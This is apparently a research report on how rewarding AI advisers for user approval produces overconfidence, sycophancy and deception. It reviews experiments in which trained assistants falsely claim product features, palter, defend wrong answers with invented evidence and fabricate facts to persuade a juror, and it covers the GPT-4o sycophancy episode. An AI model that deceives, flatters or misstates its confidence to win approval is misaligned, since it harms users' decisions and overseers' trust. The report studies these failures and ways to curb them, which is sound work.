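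Another test is to tell the model that it will get partial credit for declining to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* did this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The credit was set so that a model should answer only if it was more than, say, 75% or 90% likely to be right. All four declined more often as the credit rose, but not often enough. At both of those levels, each model in the study would have scored higher by declining every question. If the models had been guessing only because a blank usually earns nothing, the partial credit should have stopped them. They had either kept the habit of guessing from training or misjudged how likely they were to be right.

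Neither test isolates the effect of approval, so I suggest looking at the direction of the error. If the evidence gives the repair kit a 45% chance of working, I would expect an adviser rewarded for the gain it promises to state a higher figure, such as 70%. I would expect an adviser that is merely too sure of its own conclusions to decide that the kit will probably fail and state a lower figure, such as 20%. A developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in λ and see whether the copy with the higher λ overstates good news more than bad. The comparison would be harder to interpret if raters liked a confident tone whether the news was good or bad, as Leng and colleagues' results suggest they might.

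### From the adviser's confidence to the user's

Inflated confidence matters only if users believe it. Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers and their confidence after seeing a model's answer, and also showed some of them the model's confidence. Accuracy rose by about 6 to 7 percentage points in both groups. Overconfidence rose by 4.2 points among people who saw only the answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's confidence therefore made people surer without making them significantly more accurate. Among people who were initially less confident than average, overconfidence rose by 7.0 and 14.1 points respectively. These users behaved somewhat like the credulous user in the formula, although they had no information about how reliable the model was.

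Such errors can be harmless when the user only chooses whether to buy. They do more harm when she also chooses how much to stake, and Sun and colleagues show that the resulting overinvestment can outweigh the benefit of better answers. Suppose the user in the repair-kit example can choose the size of her order, x. The order earns or loses her x, depending on whether the kit works, and also takes x²/2 in effort. If the adviser honestly reports a 55% chance that the kit works, her best order is 0.1. If it says 80% instead, she orders 0.6, and her average payoff is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.12. She would have done better to order nothing, even though the adviser was right that the kit was more likely than not to work.

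An adviser conveys confidence through its wording as well as through any probabilities it states. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that gives itself a 70% chance on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", a user who trusts the wording will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling attributes such wording to raters' preference for fluent, complete answers over hedged ones, though his paper is a philosophical argument and does not measure that preference. If a developer penalises inflated probabilities but lets raters judge the wording, the reward still favours overconfident wording.

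### Training that rewards calibration

Damani and colleagues tried to fix the numbers by rewarding calibration directly. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states its confidence q. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The best report is therefore q = p. An honest report earns p² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 55% chance of being right, reporting 55% earns an average of 0.30, reporting 90% earns 0.18, and reporting 100% earns 0.10.

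Logarithmic scoring, another standard method, also rewards honest probabilities, but Damani and colleagues show that adding it to the reward for correctness can encourage wrong answers. By this report's calculation, an answer with an honest confidence of 55% would earn −0.14 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, so the model would get a higher reward for answering wrongly.

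The model was trained on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Some of those paragraphs had been removed, so many questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The table's calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with 0 being perfect.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
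|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On questions like those in training, the calibration reward removed nearly all of the error with almost no loss of accuracy. On other subjects it removed about half, whereas training on correctness alone made the error worse. The remaining gap of 21 points is still nearly as large as the inflation the formula predicts at a λ of 0.2. In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, the error on those problems fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

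*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports the results of training three small models under a range of rewards. The results support the view that the reward itself causes much of this overconfidence. Models trained on correctness alone ended up overconfident, while those trained with Brier-type rewards ended up well calibrated. The pattern was similar across models and question sets, with one exception that the study attributes to badly formatted answers. Changing the reward can largely correct overconfidence on the kind of question used in training, whatever first caused it.

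This reward measures the realised welfare of a varied group of users who take the adviser's stated confidence at face value. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a Brier-type reward by considering users with different risk tolerances. Suppose a user gains 1 − t by acting on a right answer and loses t by acting on a wrong one. She should then act only if the answer's probability of being right is above t. If users' values of t are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each user believes the stated confidence, I find that their average gain is exactly half of the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

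The method works less well when a model starts with a narrow range of confidence levels. The usual training algorithm samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the algorithm can learn only from confidence levels that appear in those samples. If every sample gives 95%, the algorithm cannot reinforce an answer of 60%, even when 60% would have earned a higher reward.

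Calibration training also needs a correct answer to compare with the stated confidence. For most shopping advice, the developer doesn't have one when the user reads the reply, though ratings given after the outcome could help. Leng and colleagues offer two methods that don't need correct answers. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second has the reward model rate an answer without its confidence score, then rewards high confidence if that rating is above the recent average and low confidence if it is below. Both methods reduced calibration error. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first lowered it by 6.4 points in one model and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

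Both methods use the reward model's score in place of the truth. If raters like a wrong answer, the adviser gets a higher reward for stating it confidently. The second method is also flawed because its bonus rises or falls linearly with stated confidence. An adviser that can predict its rating therefore does best to claim either complete confidence or none, whereas a Brier penalty rewards intermediate levels of confidence.

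Less is known about whether users like calibrated advisers. Damani and colleagues scored their models on accuracy and calibration, not on users' ratings. Leng and colleagues report that their models did about as well as ordinary ones on two tests in which a language model grades open-ended answers. That is mildly encouraging, but those grades did not reflect any expected gain from a purchase. Cutting the stated chance from 90% to 55% reduces the shopper's expected gain from 0.80 to 0.10, so her rating would probably fall.

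If a developer trained an adviser for calibration but kept users' ratings in the reward, the adviser would still overstate its confidence somewhat. Suppose the ratings reflect the promised gain and have weight λ, and the calibration reward has weight 1 − λ. The adviser then maximises its reward by reporting p + λ/(1 − λ), where p is the probability its evidence supports. Even with λ = 0.1, it would report 66% when its evidence supports 55%.

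## What happened when models were trained on user satisfaction

The formulas above predict that an adviser rewarded for perceived helpfulness will exaggerate good news and keep quiet about flaws. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for both habits in language models before and after training on shoppers' satisfaction. It used a simulated marketplace that Liang and colleagues had built for *RLHS*. Each shopper needs one feature, such as an OLED screen, and may buy one of three products or none. She sees the prices but not the features. The assistant has a table of eight features for each product, although some features are listed only as not specified.

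Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. The shopper talked to the assistant, decided what to buy and said which of two conversations had served her better, before she could find out whether the product had the feature. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train two small assistants, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. None of the feedback depended on the outcome, so λ was effectively 1.

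Satisfaction rose steadily during training while the shoppers' utility fell. In the main experiment, average utility ended below 0, the utility of buying nothing. This is worse than in the original two-feature example, where the credulous shopper broke even. Utility also fell when the researchers trained assistants to recommend restaurants and university courses.

### Claims about the feature the shopper needs

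To find out what the assistants had learned to say, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and wrote three versions of its table. The feature was present in one, absent in another and unspecified in the third. A judge, which was another language model, then sorted the assistant's replies into claims that the feature was present, claims that it was absent, and uncertain answers. For Llama-3-8b, the results were:

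| The assistant's table | Says present, before training | Says present, after | Says absent, before | Says absent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the table did not specify the feature, and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent.

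These figures allow a version of the earlier test for telling approval-seeking from general overconfidence. If training had only made the model more willing to commit to an answer, it should also have claimed more often, without evidence, that an unspecified feature was absent. Instead, the rate of those claims fell from 16.8% to 5.8%, and the errors shifted towards the answer the shopper wanted to hear.

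The present author worked out what the change would mean for the shopper in the first blender example, in which four in ten blenders crush ice and a purchase is worth 30 or −30. Before training, a yes from this assistant would have raised the probability of a good blender to 83%. After training it would raise it only to 49%, so buying on a yes would lose her 0.6 on average. A sophisticated shopper would stop listening. A credulous shopper who still trusted the assistant as it was before training would expect to gain about 20. (The calculation leaves out blenders with unspecified features.)

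### What the model believes and what it claims

Training could have made the model worse at identifying which products had which features, or it could have changed only the model's claims about them. Liang and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with a measure they call the Bullshit Index. The name refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth.

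In a separate multiple-choice question, they asked the model whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, p. They recorded its claim to the shopper, y, as 1 for a positive claim and 0 for a negative one. The index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its lies would depend on the truth.

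After training, the index was about 0.29 higher (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.36). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

"Indifference" may be too strong a word for this change, because the index can rise even when an assistant's claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. In an example calculated for this report, an assistant has beliefs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% equally often. If it says yes whenever its belief is at least 50%, its index is 0.13. If that threshold drops to 30%, the index rises to 0.29. Some of the measured rise could therefore come from a lower threshold for saying yes, which is closer to confidence inflation than to indifference. The study found that positive claims rose most where belief was low, which fits either explanation. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge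 that the probability of a single word may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

### False claims and paltering

Unlike in the two-feature example, the model could make false statements in the marketplace. In one conversation, a shopper asks which of three microwave ovens have a quick-start button. The table doesn't specify whether the cheapest one does, but the trained Llama-3-8b says that all three do and recommends the cheapest.

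The same model palters to a shopper who needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three have one, and the cheaper of those costs $302. Before training, the assistant says so. After training, it recommends a $268 model that "may meet your requirement", and praises it for being bagless and for having no battery to run down. It never mentions that the table doesn't specify the filter. The praise is mostly true, but the shopper is left with the wrong impression about the one feature she asked about. (The assistant also calls the $268 model popular with customers, which nothing in its table supports, so the two kinds of misleading answer can occur together.)

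Liang and colleagues had another language model, o3-mini, check replies for paltering, unverified claims (confident assertions without evidence), weasel words (vague qualifiers) and empty rhetoric. In the marketplace, paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. Liang and colleagues do not say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. On a wider set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant, the trained model's paltering rose by only 7.9%.

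Prompting can also produce such answers. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that it served both the user and an institution with its own interests, paltering rose by 9.7% and unverified claims by 26.1%.

They then estimated how much each kind of language cost the shopper, using the regression

Y = β₀ + β₁ × (empty rhetoric) + β₂ × (weasel words) + β₃ × (paltering) + β₄ × (unverified claims) + error.

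Y is the shopper's utility, and each item in brackets is 1 if the judge found it in the reply and 0 if not. Each coefficient estimates how much utility changes when a reply contains that kind of language, with the other three held constant.

| In the reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
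| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

A loss of 0.89 is nearly the difference between buying the cheapest suitable product, which scores 1, and buying nothing. The change in the paltering coefficient is too large to attribute to chance, while the coefficient for unverified claims hardly changed. After training, paltering was more common and associated with worse decisions.

The regression does not control for how good the available products were, so it does not show that paltering caused all of this loss. If none of the three products has the feature, even perfect advice earns the shopper 0, and the incentive to palter is also strongest in those cases. The paper also describes the decisions as those of human evaluators without explaining how they were collected, and the shoppers in *RLHS* whose preferences were used to train the models were simulated.

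Paltering is hard to identify. Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to judge replies from the wider set of scenarios, with ten people judging each reply for each kind of language. Their agreement on paltering was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority's view on paltering 70% of the time, compared with 90% for unverified claims. It always matched the majority when at least eight in ten people agreed. The rise in false claims about product features is better established than the rise in paltering, because the judge only had to compare a reply with a table.

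### Raters who cannot check the answer

An earlier experiment tested how such training affects real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to answer two-choice questions about stories several thousand words long and to argue for its answers. One version used a reward model trained for this task to score the arguments, and another used a reward model trained on users' general preferences between chatbots.

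Thirty-five people then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them. Training hardly changed how often the model was right, but it made people accept its answers more often, by 6.0 percentage points in the first version and 9.4 in the second. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the first version and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the second. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence.

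Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in programming when they based the reward on only the two easiest tests of each program. After this training, students who checked the model's programs for up to ten minutes were 18.3 percentage points more likely to accept a faulty one.

Later work has cast doubt on the explanation for this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories, and the model in training received only the opening of each one. By GPT-4o's assessment, the opening was not enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. In their reruns, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, to about 98% of questions.

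Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to 50%. They reran only one of the three experiments, which used the general reward model, and did not repeat the tests on people.

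Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies outside the largest laboratories also have to shorten texts in training. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article.

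The measurements on people still stand after the critique, but what they show changes. In the original setup, the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could reward little except persuasiveness. The shopper who cannot look inside the blender is as unable to check the answer as that reward model, but a shop's AI assistant can usually read the product page, so it is better informed than the model in the experiment. Once the rater had the text to check against, rewarding approval improved accuracy, as it did with InstructGPT's summaries.

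### Models trained to change a listener's mind

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for changing a listener's beliefs, whether or not the listener was pleased. This reward differs from perceived helpfulness, but both depend on what the listener believes when the conversation ends, regardless of whether it is true.

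The study used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The model being trained played the prosecutor. It received a fixed list of evidence and had three rounds to persuade a juror, played by a larger language model that reported a probability of guilt after each round. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The reward was the rise in the juror's reported probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

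Because the list of evidence is fixed, a judge model can count the facts that the prosecutor invents. It also checks for 42 persuasion strategies. Wei and colleagues class 11 of these as misaligned, including distorting evidence, issuing threats and telling the juror directly what to believe. Human annotators who reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 trials agreed with 95% of them.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100. With the stubborn juror, the average rise in the probability of guilt increased from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than a quarter, and the number of invented facts rose from about one to more than six. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub,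 even though the prompt had told it to be honest about what it presented.

The juror's design made inventing evidence unusually rewarding for the prosecutor. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so, like a credulous user, it had no reason to doubt new facts. A suspicious juror might have taught the prosecutor to invent less. But a listener who is hard to convince gives no protection against lies if she doesn't check them. Training against the stubborn juror led the smaller model to use false information in nearly every trial, compared with 73% against the neutral juror.

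Wei and colleagues compared strategies across 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the prompt. Distorting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a final belief in guilt, but logical argument was also associated with success. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training could reinforce whichever the model found most easily.

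Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes. The researchers extracted these claims and asked the prosecutor model whether each was true. Models at later stages of training accepted more of the same false claims, and accepted more when asked during the trial than outside it. In the marketplace, by contrast, Liang and colleagues found that training changed the model's claims more than its beliefs. The tasks may explain the difference, since a shopping assistant has to look up one entry in a table, while a prosecutor has to keep track of a long list of evidence.

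### Attempts to keep persuasion honest

Wei and colleagues tried several ways of stopping the misconduct. Before reward training began, listing permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one. Adding examples of clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 45.1% and 16.4%. Most of this benefit disappeared once the researchers rewarded only persuasion. The models sometimes correctly identified strategies as forbidden in their written reasoning, then used them in the argument that followed.

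Models trained to recognise invented claims became almost perfect at it, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Failure to recognise such claims can therefore explain only part of the problem.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the judge found, and kept the list of strategies in the prompt. After 200 training steps, misaligned strategies had fallen by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger one. They fell further, by 72.1% and 60.5%, when the models had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples.

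The penalty also limited the models' gains in persuasiveness. Without the examples, the juror's change of belief grew by 27.3% and 26.0% during training, compared with about 76% and 132% for the models rewarded only for persuasion. (The last two figures were calculated for this report.) Most of the improvement came from less coercion, and distortion of the facts was harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty counted each strategy only once per trial, so a prosecutor that had invented one fact could invent more without further penalty.

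These results come from small models and a simulated juror, although a 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues mention that a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, also used misaligned strategies in a test of negotiating prices with suppliers. That test did not isolate the effect of training for persuasion.

### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues doubt that Wen's experiment reflects ordinary training on annotators' judgements, but they accept that training on users' feedback has given deployed chatbots an incentive to mislead. The best-documented public case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing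 instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was common.

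This account is consistent with the threshold in the two-feature example with a mixed reward. Several changes that each raised λ a little could have passed their separate tests but together raised it past the threshold. This explanation is the present author's. OpenAI has not published the weights or an experiment that removes only the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

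OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. In its first post on the episode, it also promised to revise how it used feedback and to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Users who rate advice weeks later may at least know how their decisions turned out.

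## How people rate and follow such advice

Training an AI adviser on user satisfaction harms users only if they give high ratings to advice that serves them badly and that advice changes their decisions. Either can happen without the other. For example, a shopper might enjoy a flattering answer but ignore it, or dislike a salesman but still buy what he recommends.

### What people reward

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They sent 11,587 messages to 11 models and analysed the replies that took an explicit position on something the user had done or might do. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the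 wrong in a dispute. Readers had condemned every poster in the set, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts.

The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This probably means 49 percentage points, because it matches the average of the three results and a percentage increase can't be calculated from the Reddit readers' rate of 0%. That rate also results from how the researchers chose the posts, so any model that sometimes disagreed with Reddit would exceed it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a check that depends less on readers' verdicts. They described 1,591 disputes to GPT-5.4-mini from each side in turn, and in 25% of them the model cleared both parties.

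Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic advice, on scales from 1 to 7.

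| Measure | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
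| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. In the real conflicts, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in quality ratings runs from 0.27 to 0.66. In the imagined disputes, at least, people therefore gave better ratings to advice that most outsiders would have thought worse. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been in the right, and nobody checked how their relationships turned out.

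The experiments also left out neutral replies because people often read them as approval, so we can't tell from the table whether people reward sycophancy or punish criticism. Naveed and Fain made the missing comparison by asking 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees.

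On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept wrong answers. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%.

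*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, also found that extra agreement did not raise ratings. Participants rated an especially sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points out of 5. This suggests that training on ratings would make a candid adviser about as agreeable as today's chatbots, but no more so. However, the people who tried OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update liked it, so the limit may depend on the form the agreement takes.

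People may have rated the accuracy-first version lower because of its tone, which Naveed and Fain did not control separately. Cheng and colleagues varied tone in their first experiment, and a warm, human-like style made little difference to the ratings. This suggests that people responded mainly to whether the adviser took their side.

People may prefer sycophantic chatbots for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice. In one study reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their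 choice gave the most useful advice.

A user might give a chatbot a thumbs-up for being pleasant company as well as for seeming helpful. Feeling understood also benefits her, but a measure of welfare based only on her decision leaves that benefit out.

### Ratings before and after the truth

A direct test of the models would compare ratings given before and after people learn whether the advice was right. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered such a trial in May 2026 but do not appear to have published the results. The plan is for 800 American adults to answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's answer to 30 of them and rate each AI answer out of five stars. Half learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. Some get questions on English usage and mathematics, and others get ones about demographic groups that people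 often misjudge for political reasons.

To separate agreement from accuracy, the researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance, in two versions with nearly the same overall accuracy. When a respondent was wrong, the AI repeated her mistake 45% of the time in one version and 25% in the other. When she was right, it agreed 75% of the time in both.

Ratings given before raters learn the correct answer cannot by themselves show whether raters value agreement for its own sake, because agreement is also evidence that the AI is right. Suppose a respondent is right half the time and knows how the AI behaves. By this report's calculation, the more agreeable version has a 62.5% chance of being right when its answer matches hers and a 55% chance when it differs. For the less agreeable version, the figures are 75% and 47%. With either version, a sensible rater would give more stars to answers that agreed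 with hers, even if she cared only about accuracy.

The ratings given afterwards are more revealing. If respondents know that two answers were wrong and still prefer the one that agreed with them, they must like agreement for its own sake, and hindsight ratings would still reward it. If the preference disappears, the problem was that people rated too early. The registration reports that the smallest effect in a pilot was 0.62 standard deviations, but does not give the effect's direction.

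### What people decide

The last two rows of the table from Cheng and colleagues show outcomes closer to decisions. After a sycophantic reply, people felt more strongly that they were in the right and were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

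Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared people who had used a chatbot with people who had not. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a list of 30. The list included choosing investments, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and many of the decisions involved real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked for about three minutes to one of two chatbots. One was designed to behave like an ordinary consumer chatbot, while the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

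The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. The figure for the other chatbot was 77%. To see whether this pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot.

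The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, with people on both sides moving away from their initial leanings by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, so sycophancy did push people towards their initial leanings, but something else in the conversations pushed them the other way.

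This result surprised researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only six expected the chatbot to narrow the gap and sycophancy to work in the opposite direction.

### Why a sycophantic chatbot can moderate choices

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot told people things they had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller, which supports this explanation and makes it unlikely that the conversations merely added noise to their choices. Extra thinking time does not seem to explain the result either, because the gap did not shrink more in tasks where people took longer. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, whereas it should have narrowed it more if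 people were simply reacting against flattery.

Advice that mostly supports a user's leaning can still change her mind if more of the opposing arguments are new to her, as a calculation by the present author illustrates. Suppose she has already thought of 80% of the arguments for her leaning but only 30% of those against it (both percentages are invented). If the ordinary chatbot gives her ten arguments, on average 6.2 support her leaning and 3.8 oppose it. About 1.2 of the supporting arguments are new to her, compared with 2.7 of the opposing ones. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 1.5 supporting and 1.6 opposing arguments are new. A chatbot that gave only supporting arguments would give her two new arguments for her leaning and none against it.

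The moderating effect was widespread, with estimates pointing towards a smaller gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. The estimates did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between questions with and without a correct answer. There was even marginal evidence of a wider gap in only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. That task is the closest to buying a blender, but one such result among 30 could easily be a coincidence.

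The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, but it appears to have reduced their errors less. The difference in errors was not statistically significant in every analysis. If it is real, some users became more confident than the quality of their decisions justified.

### Whether the two studies conflict

In both studies, people who used a more sycophantic chatbot ended up closer to their original position than people who used a less sycophantic one. The studies differ on whether chatbots leave people worse off than no advice would, but only Conlon and Schwardmann tested this. Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off, but all their participants received advice.

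The kind of decision may also matter. Judging your own behaviour in a quarrel is more personal than dividing $3, though both are moral questions. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might do more harm when people's self-image is at stake.

Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, which people in a quarrel often overlook. Their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Ordinary chatbots may therefore give more one-sided advice about quarrels than about investments. A study could test this by comparing ordinary chatbots with no advice in real quarrels.

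### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Both studies leave open whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. After answering all of them, participants discussed five with an AI assistant and could change their minds. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

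The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer in that fifth conversation. Some had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, while others had received no feedback.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
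| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to rely less on the assistant that had misled them, but the assistant's record made no significant difference to people who got none. The last two rows are the best evidence, because the researchers assigned feedback at random within a single experiment, while the first two rows come from separate experiments. In the last two rows, the assistant was also always wrong on the fifth question, so everyone it persuaded gave up a correct answer.

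Even with feedback, people did not use everything they had learned. After the assistant had made four errors in four attempts, 61% of participants who were unsure about a two-option question still adopted its answer. By the present author's calculation, someone who initially treated every rate of accuracy as equally likely should by then give the assistant's next answer a one-in-six chance of being right, and so should pick the other option.

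The assistant's arguments had some effect beyond that of its recommendation alone. When participants had confidently chosen the right answer, conversations with the assistant persuaded 42% of them across all the groups, while a bare statement that the AI recommended the other answer persuaded only 17%. In the analysis of all four experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

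### Human persuaders

The last experiment compared GPT-5 with people given the same task, arguing for an assigned answer. All the participants they tried to persuade received feedback. Overall, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human persuaders 65% of the time. GPT-5 was more persuasive when it had a good record. When it had been right in all four earlier conversations, it persuaded 90% of participants in the fifth, compared with 55% when it had been right in two. For human persuaders, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

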